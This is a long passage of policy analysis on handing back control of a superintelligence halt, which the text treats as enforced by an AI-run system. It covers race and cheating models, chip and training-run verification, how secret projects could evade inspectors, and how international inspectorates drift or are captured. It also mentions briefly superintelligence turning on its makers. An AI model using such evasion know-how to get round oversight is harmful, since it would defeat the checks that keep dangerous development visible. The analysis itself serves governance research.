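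Opinion on world government depends on the counting method too. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. International majorities rejected the idea only when the question didn't specify what kind of world government and every country got equal weight. The same answers can therefore produce a yes or a no, depending on the weighting somebody has to choose before counting them.

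### How the United States gave up the internet's naming system

Between 2014 and 2016, the American government gave up a small but worldwide power over the internet to a recipient it had helped to define. The domain name system translates names, such as those ending in .com or .uk, into numerical addresses. The root zone file, at the top of this system, lists all these endings and the computers responsible for them. The US Commerce Department had to approve changes to this file, while a California nonprofit called ICANN did much of the daily work under contract.

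The government had already named the kind of recipient in a 1998 policy statement, which committed it to letting the private sector take over. It hoped to finish the transition by September 2000, but in 2005 it announced that it would keep its role. That decision became harder to defend in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance online.

In March 2014 the responsible agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), announced that it would hand over its role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, governments and civil society groups that take part in running the internet. It asked ICANN to bring them together to write a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to strengthen this shared model of governance, keep the naming system secure and stable, meet the needs of its users worldwide, and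 keep the internet open. NTIA also said it would reject any plan that gave the role to a government-led or intergovernmental body, citing resolutions that both houses of Congress had passed with bipartisan support.

The exclusion was popular in the United States, where the US Chamber of Commerce strongly supported it (ICANN, 2014). Abroad, the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 welcomed the handover, according to IFEX, which noted that one government's control had caused concern. The most obvious intergovernmental successor was the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Its head also welcomed the announcement, praising governance "free from regulation by any one government" (CircleID, 2014).

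The United States chose the convener, the principles, the kind of recipient to rule out and a list of organisations for ICANN to work with, though it didn't name the recipient. ICANN, as convener, also stood to gain. Milton Mueller, a Syracuse University professor quoted by CircleID, warned that ICANN, like any other organisation, wanted autonomy, and that others on the internet would have to keep it in check. Until the handover, the main restraint on ICANN was the threat that the government could move the contract to someone else.

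To draft the plan, one group combined proposals from the communities that manage names, numbers and technical standards, while another wrote new rules to hold ICANN to account. Under these rules, representatives of ICANN's users and of governments can together reject its budget and remove its directors. NTIA kept its role until the plan was ready, extending the contract by a year to allow time, and accepted the plan in June 2016. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 30 September.

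A holder could copy much of this by publishing principles, keeping the halt running while others write the plan, and excluding the recipients it thinks most dangerous. For a halt, the exclusion should probably be the reverse of the one in ICANN's case, ruling out private companies and any single state. Ruling out a few candidates is easier to justify than choosing the recipient, because it leaves most of the choice to others. The holder should also avoid having the most likely recipient convene the process, which is what happened with ICANN.

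The comparison is weaker on enforcement. The American role was mostly clerical, and network operators used the official root zone file voluntarily, so they could have switched to another if the United States had abused its position. Congress and the courts could also have stopped NTIA. In the running case, nobody could opt out of the enforcing system or stop the holder. NTIA judged for itself whether the plan met its criteria, which was tolerable given those checks. The holder should let outsiders make that judgement and be bound by it.

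## Whether states would resume the race

The United States could safely give up the internet's naming system partly because nobody stood to gain much by breaking it, but governments that regained authority over AI would have strong reasons to break a halt. The main objection to returning that authority is therefore that it could bring back the danger that prompted the halt.

Before the halt, companies and states raced because each expected the others to build superintelligence if it held back. The holder took away their ability to race but not their reasons for racing. Once governments control the sensors and switches on their own territory, each will again wonder what the others are doing, and a government that expects to lose a race has reason to start early. Yudkowsky thinks everyone would die if even one of them built superintelligence.

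Defenders of national governments can reply that conditions would differ from those before the halt, because governments would know more about one another's computing and would have gone two years without large training runs. Whether this makes a new race less likely depends on what the halt has changed.

### What two years would change

A halt doesn't erase knowledge. Developers have published many of their methods and models, and after two years almost all the engineers who know how to use them are still of working age. Only a halt lasting decades would make a new race start much more slowly. Winning a race also looks more valuable after the halt, and its value more certain, because generals who could once only guess that AI would decide the balance of power have now watched one group use it to overrule every state.

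The number of chips would probably grow during the halt in the running case, which forbids large training runs but lets companies run existing models, so they still have reason to buy chips. Suppose a government controls 100,000 high-end chips and a dangerous system takes 10^27 operations to train (both figures are invented). At the speed assumed earlier for the small sites, and with no losses from linking the chips, training takes about 289 days. If the number of chips doubles every year, training would take 72 days after two years of the halt. If researchers also make training three times as efficient each year, it would take eight days. Breakout time therefore shrinks during a halt that does not restrict chipmaking or research.

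People may take the danger more seriously after the halt, because somebody took such a drastic step or because two years of safety research produced better evidence. They may also take it less seriously because nothing terrible happened, even though that is what one would expect if the halt had worked. Governments that resented the halt would be especially inclined to think the holder had exaggerated the danger.

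### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how much these changes matter. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a forbidden system in secret. It gains G if it succeeds and loses S if inspectors catch it first, which happens with probability d. Its average gain from cheating is (1 − d)G − dS, which is positive when d is below G/(G + S). If G is 10 and S is 5, the government gains on average from cheating whenever the chance of detection is below two-thirds.

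A heavier penalty lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If the penalty is 10, inspectors need to catch only half of all cheats. If there is no penalty, states gain by cheating unless detection is certain. A permanent member of the Security Council that can veto its own punishment faces almost no penalty, though it would still lose the money it had spent on the project.

Fear that the other side will cheat raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating. Suppose a government would lose 20 if a rival secretly succeeded, and it thinks there is a 25% chance of this, so it expects to lose 5 by staying honest. If its own secret success would cancel that loss, success is worth 15 instead of 10, and cheating is worthwhile if the detection rate is below 15/20, or 75%. If it thinks the rival has a 50% chance, the threshold is 80%. The rival can reason in the same way, so two governments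 with no wish to cheat could each decide to do so. Inspections help by reassuring honest governments as well as by catching dishonest ones.

Breakout time matters because inspectors have to find a secret project before it finishes. If they have a 10% chance of finding it in any month, a longer breakout time makes them more likely to find it in time.

| Breakout time | Chance of catching the project | Does cheating pay at a threshold of two-thirds? | At a threshold of 80%? |
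|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 47% | Yes | Yes |
| 12 months | 72% | No | Yes |
| 24 months | 92% | No | No |

The halt holds if breakout takes at least 11 months when states do not fear a rival, and at least 16 months with the stronger fear. A regime could therefore fail because more plentiful chips had shortened breakout, even if the inspectors and penalties had not changed.

So far the model assumes that a superintelligence would obey whoever built it. Suppose the government thinks there is a 5% chance that the superintelligence would kill everyone, and counts this as a loss of 100. Success is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 47%. If the government puts the danger at 10%, success is worth −1, and it shouldn't cheat even if there are no inspectors. Persuading governments that the danger is real could therefore deter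 cheating more than a large increase in inspections would. The effect is weaker if a government believes that a rival will build the system anyway, because the government would then face much of the danger whether or not it cheated.

The numbers are invented, and governments don't decide by multiplying them. Leaders may also disagree with their own generals about what success is worth. But the model helps identify what a recipient could change: the chance of detection, the penalty, the breakout time and the fear.

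### A race among several teams

If the halt did collapse, the danger would depend on how carefully the racers worked. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first superintelligence. Each has a level of ability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The chance that the winner's system causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's score depends on how much it dislikes that rival.

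Suppose each team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and ability varies evenly between 0 and 1. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a care level of 1/n. Two teams then run a 50% risk of disaster, and five run an 80% risk. If each team instead thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own, two teams take full care and run no risk, but five still run a 60% risk.

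Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also conclude, more surprisingly, that information about the teams' abilities can make the race more dangerous. In the hostile case, if each team learns its own ability, the average risk rises to about 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because weak teams take more chances. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the averages are the same, but the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so the risk is 70% when the leader is 0.3 ahead and 95% when it is 0.05 ahead.

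This is bad news for a world coming out of a halt, where nobody has trained a large model for two years and the leading countries may be close together. It also counts against a full return of power to all states, since more governments could enter the race, though most of the nearly two hundred would lack the chips. The case for openness becomes more complicated too, because governments need to know that their rivals are keeping to the limit, but a public register of everyone's chips would also show them how close a race would be. The recipient could report only whether each site is below the limit, although a government that distrusts the recipient would want to see the figures.

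The model leaves out agreements, so it describes what happens after one fails. It also assumes that a careful enough team can build superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky argues that no team can do this with present methods, and if he is right, two racers are hardly better than five.

### What inspectors could check now

The chance of detection depends on methods that are mostly unfinished. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could rerun a sample of a data centre's reported work in a facility that both sides trust, but no such facility exists. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can run a model for users but many groups can't train one together. This would need only small changes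 to existing equipment. A third method is to attach a secure processor to each chip to check its activity. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

They conclude that verifying many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, if governments allow enough access, because physical inspection can often replace technology that isn't ready. In the running case, the enforcing system already verifies the halt. But governments that wanted to check it independently would need these methods, and should start developing them long before the handover.

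Limits on research are harder to check than limits on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 possible methods. It cites a study by Scher's colleague Barnett, which found that researchers used less computing power than eight high-end chips provide to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 such chips without declaring them, so much of this research would fit inside the exemption. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size.

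Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that they would become harder to deal with if AI systems learned to do most AI research themselves. Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, who can change their minds and reveal it. A project staffed by AI systems would need only the chips. Scher therefore recommends checking the code of training runs at known sites for unfamiliar methods. With these checks, a secret project could still make discoveries on a few chips, but it would risk exposure as soon as it used a large monitored site to exploit them.

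He expects intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to help the most in finding secret projects. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family. Inspectors in other fields have strong formal powers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so. A right that governments are too polite or too nervous to use adds little to the chance of detection, so AI inspections without notice should be routine.

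Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls this speculative, and it probably fits companies and academics better than a government that has decided to break the law it signed. He also warns that governments could misuse the methods for political repression, which makes it harder to avoid handing monitoring tools to dictators. He remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

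### Plan A

The strongest argument that states can hold back while checking on one another is *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project released in July 2026. It describes year by year how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by following what it calls Plan A. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

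Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how Plan A is designed for governments that expect each other to cheat. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because few companies can design or make them. They then trace existing chips through power use and sales records, and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of all chips. It calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous system it could, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. China has a reason to join because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing.

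The plan is also meant to answer the worry that a halt can't last. It is based on the view that an agreement that does nothing for fifty years will probably collapse, that a hidden project would eventually catch up, and that better chips and methods will one day let a university laboratory train a dangerous system. The two governments therefore raise the limit together in the early 2030s, at a pace both can monitor. They pause in the middle of the decade, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems in guarded data centres to work on alignment.

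Parts of Plan A would be easier after an AI-enforced halt. The holder has already found every large computing site, which is a big part of the plan's first stage, and it could give both governments the same records. But Plan A would lift the halt in stages, so a recipient that adopted it would be betting that AI systems as capable as top experts can be contained. Barnett and Scher's agreed halt, which could last for decades, avoids that bet.

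In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a shared danger doesn't settle who ends up more powerful. The United States has reason to refuse an agreement that gives China American methods and time to catch up, while China will see an agreement that preserves the American lead as a way to contain it. Better inspections don't help when no division of the benefits is acceptable to both. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a government has broken a rule but gives it no reason to stay in the agreement as technology and leaders change. Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and others would also want something in return for their cooperation.

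According to Friedman, the individual authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening, and their own analysis puts the chance that the agreement collapses or suffers serious damage within ten years at about 48%. If that risk stayed the same each decade, the chance would reach 86% within thirty years. This is a strong argument both for the AI Futures Project's hurry and against relying on national governments alone for a halt that needs decades.

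Friedman's point about relative power is the most serious, though a halt weakens it. Before a halt, the leader has to give up a race it expects to win. In the running case nobody is racing, so a government gives up much less by keeping the existing limit. The argument would return as soon as governments discussed raising the limit, because they would have to agree on who benefits. Rivals can leave a limit alone more easily than they can agree on a new one, which is another reason to make the halt continue by default.

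In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that limits on data centres would fail if researchers published a method efficient enough to run on ordinary hardware. He wanted American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories and criminal penalties for spreading dangerous research. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments learned of such a method and kept it from everyone else, each could run a superintelligence without the other knowing. However thorough the inspections, the deal would then survive only if both governments feared the technology enough to leave it alone when nobody was watching. In the cheating model, a government this fearful is the one that puts the danger at 10%.

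### What happened to other limits on weapons

States have often agreed to hold back on a dangerous technology, and their agreements have failed for different reasons. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their navies. They fixed their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75, capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and mostly stopped building them for ten years. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers until the three largest limited those too in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower share. Japan demanded equality and, when refused, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

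The naval treaties had no inspectors, and some governments cheated. In 1936 an Italian cruiser had to dock at Gibraltar after an explosion, and the British discovered that it exceeded the treaty's limit. But the treaties ended because one party would no longer accept its place in the ratio, as one would expect from Friedman's argument, and not because of cheating. MIRI's draft treaty avoids an insulting ratio by giving every country the same limit, but a government that led before the halt may still see equality as a loss.

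The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can cheat if nobody inspects it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons but has no inspectors. It then expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected violations but got their first detailed account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

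This supports Scher's faith in whistleblowers, though one took about sixteen years to appear, and a hidden AI project might need far less time. The programme also shows the effect of fear. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their sites in 1991 and found that they didn't. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections this didn't reassure the Soviet Union.

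In North Korea's case, inspectors did find the problem. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal and agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactors. That deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

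In the cheating model, getting caught ends the project, but North Korea was caught and carried on. If a government can still finish after being caught, it gains 10 from success and loses 5 to the penalty, so it comes out ahead even when detection is certain. Detection therefore does little to deter cheating unless somebody can stop the project in time. The ability to stop a project is the biggest difference between an AI-enforced halt and arms control, and it is why the handover of enforcement matters so much. If each government takes over the switches on its own territory, a government that wants to break out can stop using them, and the others would again have to rely on sanctions and airstrikes.

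New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of the conflict over Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Verification worked in both cases, but a dispute about other things or a change of president ended the agreement. An agreement on AI that included the United States and China would have to survive a crisis over Taiwan.

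Other limits have held for a long time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and none has tested there since. Fallout and flashes make such tests very hard to hide, and cheating offered little gain because underground testing remained legal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has kept military bases and weapons tests off a continent where few governments wanted them, and any consultative member may inspect any station. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than its failures suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but nine have them today. Many countries that held back, such as West Germany, had a nuclear-armed ally.

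These cases suggest that limits last when cheating is easy to see or gains a state little, or when somebody protects the states that hold back. A large training run is fairly easy to see at a monitored site. But a government would expect to gain far more from superintelligence than from an atmospheric test, unless it believed the system would turn on its makers, and no ally could protect a country whose rival had superintelligence. A halt that has to last for decades would therefore probably fail if all authority returned to states with no common enforcement. It would be more likely to last if the return made an exception for enforcement, because a government that broke the halt would still face a working enforcement system.

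### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they are a long way from anything like Plan A. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of safety talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired a first session that month, and that the two sides set the next for 27 November. They have agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

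On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government has announced a limit on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres.

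The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi Jinping said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said afterwards that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, and without monitoring, violations would go undetected.

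Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough and that the presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December. In the days after the summit, Bessent said of the AI race that "we must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) In the cheating model's terms, both men were saying that success is worth a great deal.

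The talks could still be useful to a future recipient. Officials who have warned each other about real incidents would know whom to call if a sensor failed or a data centre went dark, and shared test methods would help them judge whether a model was dangerous. The gradual approach that Scher and colleagues describe also begins with joint warnings and shared information. But a holder that stepped down now would hand authority to two governments that want human control of AI but also want to win the race.

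## How technical international bodies drift or are captured

Governments that want human control of AI but also want to win the race have a good reason to accept outside monitoring. A shared technical body could run detection and enforcement for all of them, so that none had to rely on a rival's word. But its staff would have their own careers and opinions, and some member governments would be much stronger than others. The body could drift from its task, or one member or industry could capture it. Existing international bodies have failed in both ways, and protecting against one failure often makes the other more likely.

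### Why governments delegate

Political scientists often treat an international organisation as an agent that works for its member states. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the states, as principals, can take back. States delegate because specialists can do some jobs better than foreign ministries, because rivals need a neutral body to settle disputes, and because a government's promise is easier to believe when somebody else judges whether the government has kept it. The last reason matters most for a halt, since rivals have little reason to trust a government's own report that it has no forbidden training runs.

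Agency slack occurs when an agent acts independently in ways its principal doesn't want. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish shirking, in which the agent does as little as it can, from slippage, in which it pursues its own aims. Inspectors who shirked would visit only the easy sites while still handing in their reports on time. Slippage could do more harm, because a staff of former AI engineers might work hard and gradually turn the body into an institute that argues for resuming AI development.

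States try to prevent drift by carefully choosing the body they delegate to, monitoring its work, and punishing it with budget cuts or dismissals. They can also give it detailed rules instead of letting it decide how to reach a goal. Formal discretion doesn't guarantee real freedom. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, for example, could decide which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but the United States and other members of the Security Council pressed them constantly for particular results.

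Hawkins and colleagues conclude that good controls are not inherently harder to design for an international body than for a domestic agency. That is doubtful in the running case, because their account assumes that governments can take back the authority they delegate. A body that ran the enforcing system could switch off the computing sites of governments trying to dismiss it. The governments might also fail to agree to dismiss it, as the Security Council has failed to agree to close its mission in Kosovo. The staff's authority should therefore end on a fixed date unless governments renew it, while the standing order to stop forbidden runs should remain in force.

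### Failure by following the rules

Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, object that the principal–agent account can't explain much unless one already knows what the agent wants. Assuming that officials want bigger budgets and more power doesn't always work, since many NATO officials opposed enlarging their organisation. Barnett and Finnemore think many failures come from the same rules and expertise that make a bureaucracy useful. Officials who apply rules look neutral, so people defer to them, and the officials' categories then shape what everyone else does. The UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee, for example, greatly affects the lives of thousands of people. A halt would give the same kind of power to whoever decided what counts as an AI chip.

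Staff can come to care about a rule more than its purpose. UN officials have treated elections as a sign that a mission had succeeded, even where the vote was premature. In Bosnia, elections ratified the ethnic division that outsiders had intervened to prevent. Inspectors of a halt could make a similar mistake if they kept counting training operations long after better methods had made 10^24 operations enough to build something dangerous.

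Staff may also apply the same remedy everywhere. Critics of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) say that in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s it prescribed the budget cuts and high interest rates it had used in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not overspent. The IMF later admitted that this had made the crisis worse.

Exceptions can become normal too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in her study of the 1986 space shuttle *Challenger* explosion, where engineers had accepted one small departure from the safety rules after another. Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study of it in an international organisation, but they suggest the refugee agency as an example. Before 1980 the agency insisted that refugees' return home be safe and voluntary. It later began to weigh this principle against other goals, such as building peace, and involuntary returns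 became more common. In the running case, suppose the recipient's staff grant one exemption a year for useful medical models, each 20% larger than the last. No single exemption looks alarming, but after thirteen years the exempt runs would be more than ten times the limit. The staff should have to compare every exemption with the original limit and explain the whole difference.

Staff who get little feedback can lose touch with the facts. The anthropologist James Ferguson compared the World Bank's description of Lesotho with what historians and geographers knew, and found that the Bank had described a country with exactly the problems it knew how to solve. An inspectorate for a halt would get even less feedback, because years without a detected breach could mean either that the halt was working or that inspectors were missing breaches. Planting test breaches, as proposed for national inspectors,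 would give the inspectorate some feedback.

Barnett and Finnemore present these as tendencies, and they chose their cases to illustrate failure, so the cases don't show how often failure happens. They expect more trouble when a body has a vague mission, weak feedback and a strong professional culture. A narrow treaty would fix only the vague mission.

### How strong states get around the rules

Randall Stone, a political scientist who has studied the IMF's archives, attributes the problem to the unequal power of member states. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) distinguishes formal power, such as votes and vetoes, from informal power, such as a private word with the head of the organisation, and structural power, which states have if they could do well without the organisation. A state with structural power can't credibly promise to obey a rule that would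 hurt it badly. Weaker states therefore let it take temporary control when it cares intensely about something, and in return they get more votes in ordinary times than their strength would justify.

Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* that the IMF's weak board and strong management preserve a back channel through which the United States can control it. As a result, the IMF has lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries. It has also changed its rules to fit its practice. In 2002 it introduced a framework for unusually large loans, which Stone describes as an attempt to reconcile the formal rules with what it was already doing.

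Other countries can accept this bargain for loans because a bad loan does limited damage. Under a halt, the United States or China would care most when it wanted to start training again, and a few months of control might be enough to do irreversible harm. Weaker states should refuse the bargain at the start because, as with the US–China council, both countries have less to bargain with while the enforcing system works.

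Stone also observes that informal influence is easier to exert over an executive with wide discretion than over judges who must justify their decisions with legal reasoning. A panel that hears arguments and publishes its reasons should therefore decide on exemptions from the limit, and the head of the technical body should not be able to grant them alone.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. Its members reappointed their first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, by acclamation in May 2000, for a second term ending in May 2005. In early 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, asked him to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that the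 real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation. Iraq's membership would have sent his inspectors there a year before the American invasion.

Bustani's removal depended on the voting rules. In March the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in him, and got 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes (Stanič, 2004, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). The United States then called a special session of the full conference, where removal needed only two-thirds of the members present and voting. On 22 April the conference removed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Each vote would have gone the other way under the other body's rule, because 77% of the Council members who voted for or against the motion supported it, while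 fewer than half of the states at the conference voted to remove him.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, a court for international civil servants. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, set the dismissal aside. The judges called the conference's reasons extremely vague. They also held that members can't dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they like, because the fixed term protects that person from political pressure. Members might dismiss a director for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

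The OPCW had to pay Bustani his salary up to May 2005 and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and a successor had been doing it for about a year. Members who want a director gone can treat such a sum as the price of removal. A treaty on the halt should therefore keep the director in office until judges have ruled on the removal, with a deputy making any decision that can't wait.

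Whether the OPCW was captured remains disputed. Bustani said that the United States had threatened to withhold its funding if he stayed. The Administrative Tribunal didn't rule on this claim because it had already decided for him on other grounds. The members were correcting agency slack if the American charges were true, but if Bustani's account is true, one member forced out an independent director-general. Because the vote would have looked the same either way, a dismissal needs specific charges and a neutral judge.

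### The Doing Business report

The World Bank's annual report *Doing Business* ranked about 190 economies by how easy their laws made it to start and run a company. Investors read it, and governments worked hard to move up the ranking. In August 2020 the Bank suspended the report after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, and later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

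In 2017, World Bank staff calculated that China would fall from 78th to 85th in the Bank's next Doing Business ranking, according to a September 2021 report by the law firm WilmerHale. Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank, and the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. The report found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed the team to look again. The staff considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's, then changed some of the Chinese figures, and China stayed 78th. Two years later, the staff altered data so that Saudi Arabia, rather than Jordan, led the list of most improved countries.

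The Bank ended the report the day it published these findings. Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, rejected the conclusions about her. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept her in office, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

The pressure came from the staff's own superiors, who knew what an important shareholder wanted while the Bank needed that shareholder's money. The staff changed only a few technical figures, and nobody had to dismiss a director or win a vote. A body overseeing a halt would make many similar judgements, such as whether two linked training runs count as one. It should receive its money under a fixed formula, several years in advance, so that it never has to ask a government for funds while judging that government. The Bank could have published its raw data for outsiders to check, but an inspectorate would have to keep much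 of its data secret, so its inspectors from rival countries would have to check one another's calculations.

### Aid for votes

A powerful state can also influence the governments that supervise a body. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, tested whether the United States pays for votes in the Security Council. Elected members serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately, so the study could compare the aid a country received on and off the Council. It used data on American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, and controlled for each country's usual level of aid and for changes in aid over time.

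Kuziemko and Werker found that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59% while it was on the UN Security Council. This average is imprecise, since their standard error is consistent with anything from no increase to about 150%. The pattern across years is more convincing. Members got almost no extra American aid in the third of years when *The New York Times* mentioned the Security Council least, and nearly 170% more in the third when it mentioned the Council most. Aid began to rise in the year a country was elected and returned to about its old level after the country left.

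This timing counts against the more innocent explanations. If aid rose because a seat drew attention to a poor country's needs, the increase should have lasted after the term ended. If countries won seats because they were becoming more important in the world, their aid should not have depended on whether a crisis occurred during their term. Later research found that the extra money went only to members that voted with the United States.

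Kuziemko and Werker also report a mathematical argument that temporary members' votes shouldn't be worth buying. By a standard measure of voting power, each permanent member has 19.6% of the power in the Council and each temporary member less than 0.2%. But the measure ignores that a large majority makes a decision look more legitimate.

In the running case, suppose the five permanent members agree to lift the halt and need four more votes. Average American aid in the data was about $26 million a year per country, so a 170% increase would be about $45 million. Four votes at that rate would cost $180 million a year in 1996 prices, much less than a large AI data centre. A vote that might endanger everyone would probably cost more, and rich members don't need aid. Still, the sum is small enough that nobody should rely on the elected members to stop the permanent five. Also requiring two-thirds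 of the General Assembly would raise the price, because it would take about 125 more votes.

### Inspectors in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a competent inspector with no power to enforce. Its staff check that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In January 2023 they found uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, close to the level used in bombs, at an Iranian site. They also tracked Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which they estimated at 440.9 kilograms in mid-June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

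On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its obligations. Its main further option was to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any punishment. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran accused the IAEA of helping to bring about the attack and suspended cooperation, and the inspectors left in early July.

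Inspectors later returned to some sites that the bombs had not hit, but not to the three most important sites. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. UN sanctions returned later that month, and Iran abandoned the agreement in November after the IAEA's board passed another resolution against the country. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the IAEA still could not verify how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. That April, American and Iranian negotiators bargained in Islamabad over a stockpile that no inspector had checked for ten months.

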